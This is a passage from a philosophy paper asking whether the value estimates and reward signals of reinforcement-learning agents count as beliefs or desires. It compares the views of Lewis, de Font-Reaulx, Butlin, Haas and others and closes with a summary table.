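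The reward-as-evidence view survives this objection because it doesn't need the thesis Lewis attacked. De Font-Reaulx's agent can estimate the basic value of an act given that it performs the act, and this estimate would be 0.6 both before and after the friend's remark. The estimate has the same form as Jeffrey's formula, with basic value as the measure of worth. But the agent then has both beliefs about θ and a standing tendency to pursue whatever θ makes valuable. No evidence about θ could correct that tendency, so it isn't a belief. De Font-Reaulx seems to accept this, since he says in his dissertation that estimates of value differ from estimates of other quantities, such as weight, because they govern behaviour. It would be more accurate to say that the estimate is a belief and the way the agent uses it supplies the desire.

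Lewis's proof also depends on a contested measure of desirability, Jeffrey's formula, which treats an act as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about, and taking the job doesn't make it a good job. On that theory, the desirability of taking the job would also rise to 0.75, so this example would no longer separate belief from desire.

### Estimates that feed into reasoning

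Butlin's 2024 conditions on desire require an agent to choose by practical reasoning and to revise its desires through a process that tends to make them cohere. A critic can help an agent meet both conditions. A planner that scores imagined outcomes with its critic is reasoning about what serves its aims, if only in a thin sense, and a single reward signal pulls all the critic's estimates towards one standard. But an estimate on its own meets neither condition. The robot with cached values doesn't work out what its turn will achieve, so it fails the first condition even if its estimates are coherent.

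These conditions may be too strict. The salt rats didn't seem to be reasoning when they rushed to the lever, yet it is natural to say that they wanted salt. The conditions may describe only the kind of desire humans have.

In a talk in 2026, Butlin made a finer distinction between kinds of value estimate. His subject was valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad, and he set aside whether any machine is conscious. He proposes that such a state must pick out something present or imagined and motivate a response that amounts to a judgement of it:

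- If the state is about an action, such as touching a bruise, the response is to continue or stop.
- If it is about a situation, such as a beautiful view, the response is to pursue or avoid it.
- If it is about an object, such as a rearing cobra, the response is to approach or withdraw.

He contrasts these with a person who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning. The turn isn't a judgement of anything. The frozen robot at the fork may be in the same position.

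Butlin then suggests that AlphaGo's scores for imagined positions are candidates for this kind of evaluation, because they influence its choice of move. A deep Q-network, which learns to play video games, outputs an estimated value for each available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest value. Butlin thinks these outputs are "more like feelings of motivation", because they come at the end of evaluating actions, whereas AlphaGo's scores feed into further processing.

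Two robots at the fork can differ in the same way. One imagines reaching the bell, gives that outcome a value of 1, and uses this value to work out that it should go left. The other has a stored value of 0.9 for turning left and simply turns. They have learned the same facts about reward and behave identically, but on Butlin's account only the first evaluates the bell, while the second is closer to feeling drawn to the left.

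The difference may be less deep than this suggests. If an engineer added a search to the second robot that used its stored action values to score the ends of imagined paths, those values would feed into further processing without having changed. Butlin put a question mark beside the requirement that evaluations must feed into further cognition, and he says the theory needs a fuller account of what such states have to do. If the distinction does hold up, Haas's definition covers two kinds of state, because it counts an attribution of expected value as a desire whether it scores an imagined outcome or directly prompts an action.

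Philosophers developed most of these theories for people and animals. The table extends them to an agent with a critic and an actor, and the entries for the actor are the least certain.

| Position | The critic's estimate | The reward signal | The actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaly and Schroeder | An expectation, which can't be a desire | Something the agent wants is something it is set up to treat as a reward | Acts on expectations that desires helped to form |
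| Pober | A desire, if it responds to cues for the thing wanted | Corrects the desire when the thing arrives | Carries out the desire |
| Haas | A desire, if the agent uses it for selection | Attributing reward to something is also a way of wanting it | Selects what has the higher value |
| Sripada | A prediction of reward that steers behaviour | Comes from a reward function that fixes the ultimate aims | Serves those aims as well as the predictions allow |
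| Aronowitz | Part of what a person values | Also only part of it | Chooses among options whose boundaries can express values |
| de Font-Reaulx | A belief about basic value that governs behaviour | Evidence of basic value | Pursues whatever the belief ranks highest |
| Butlin | An evaluation if it feeds into further thought, otherwise closer to a feeling of motivation | Can help desires cohere, but isn't needed at the moment of choice | Has desires of the human kind only if it reasons about what to do |
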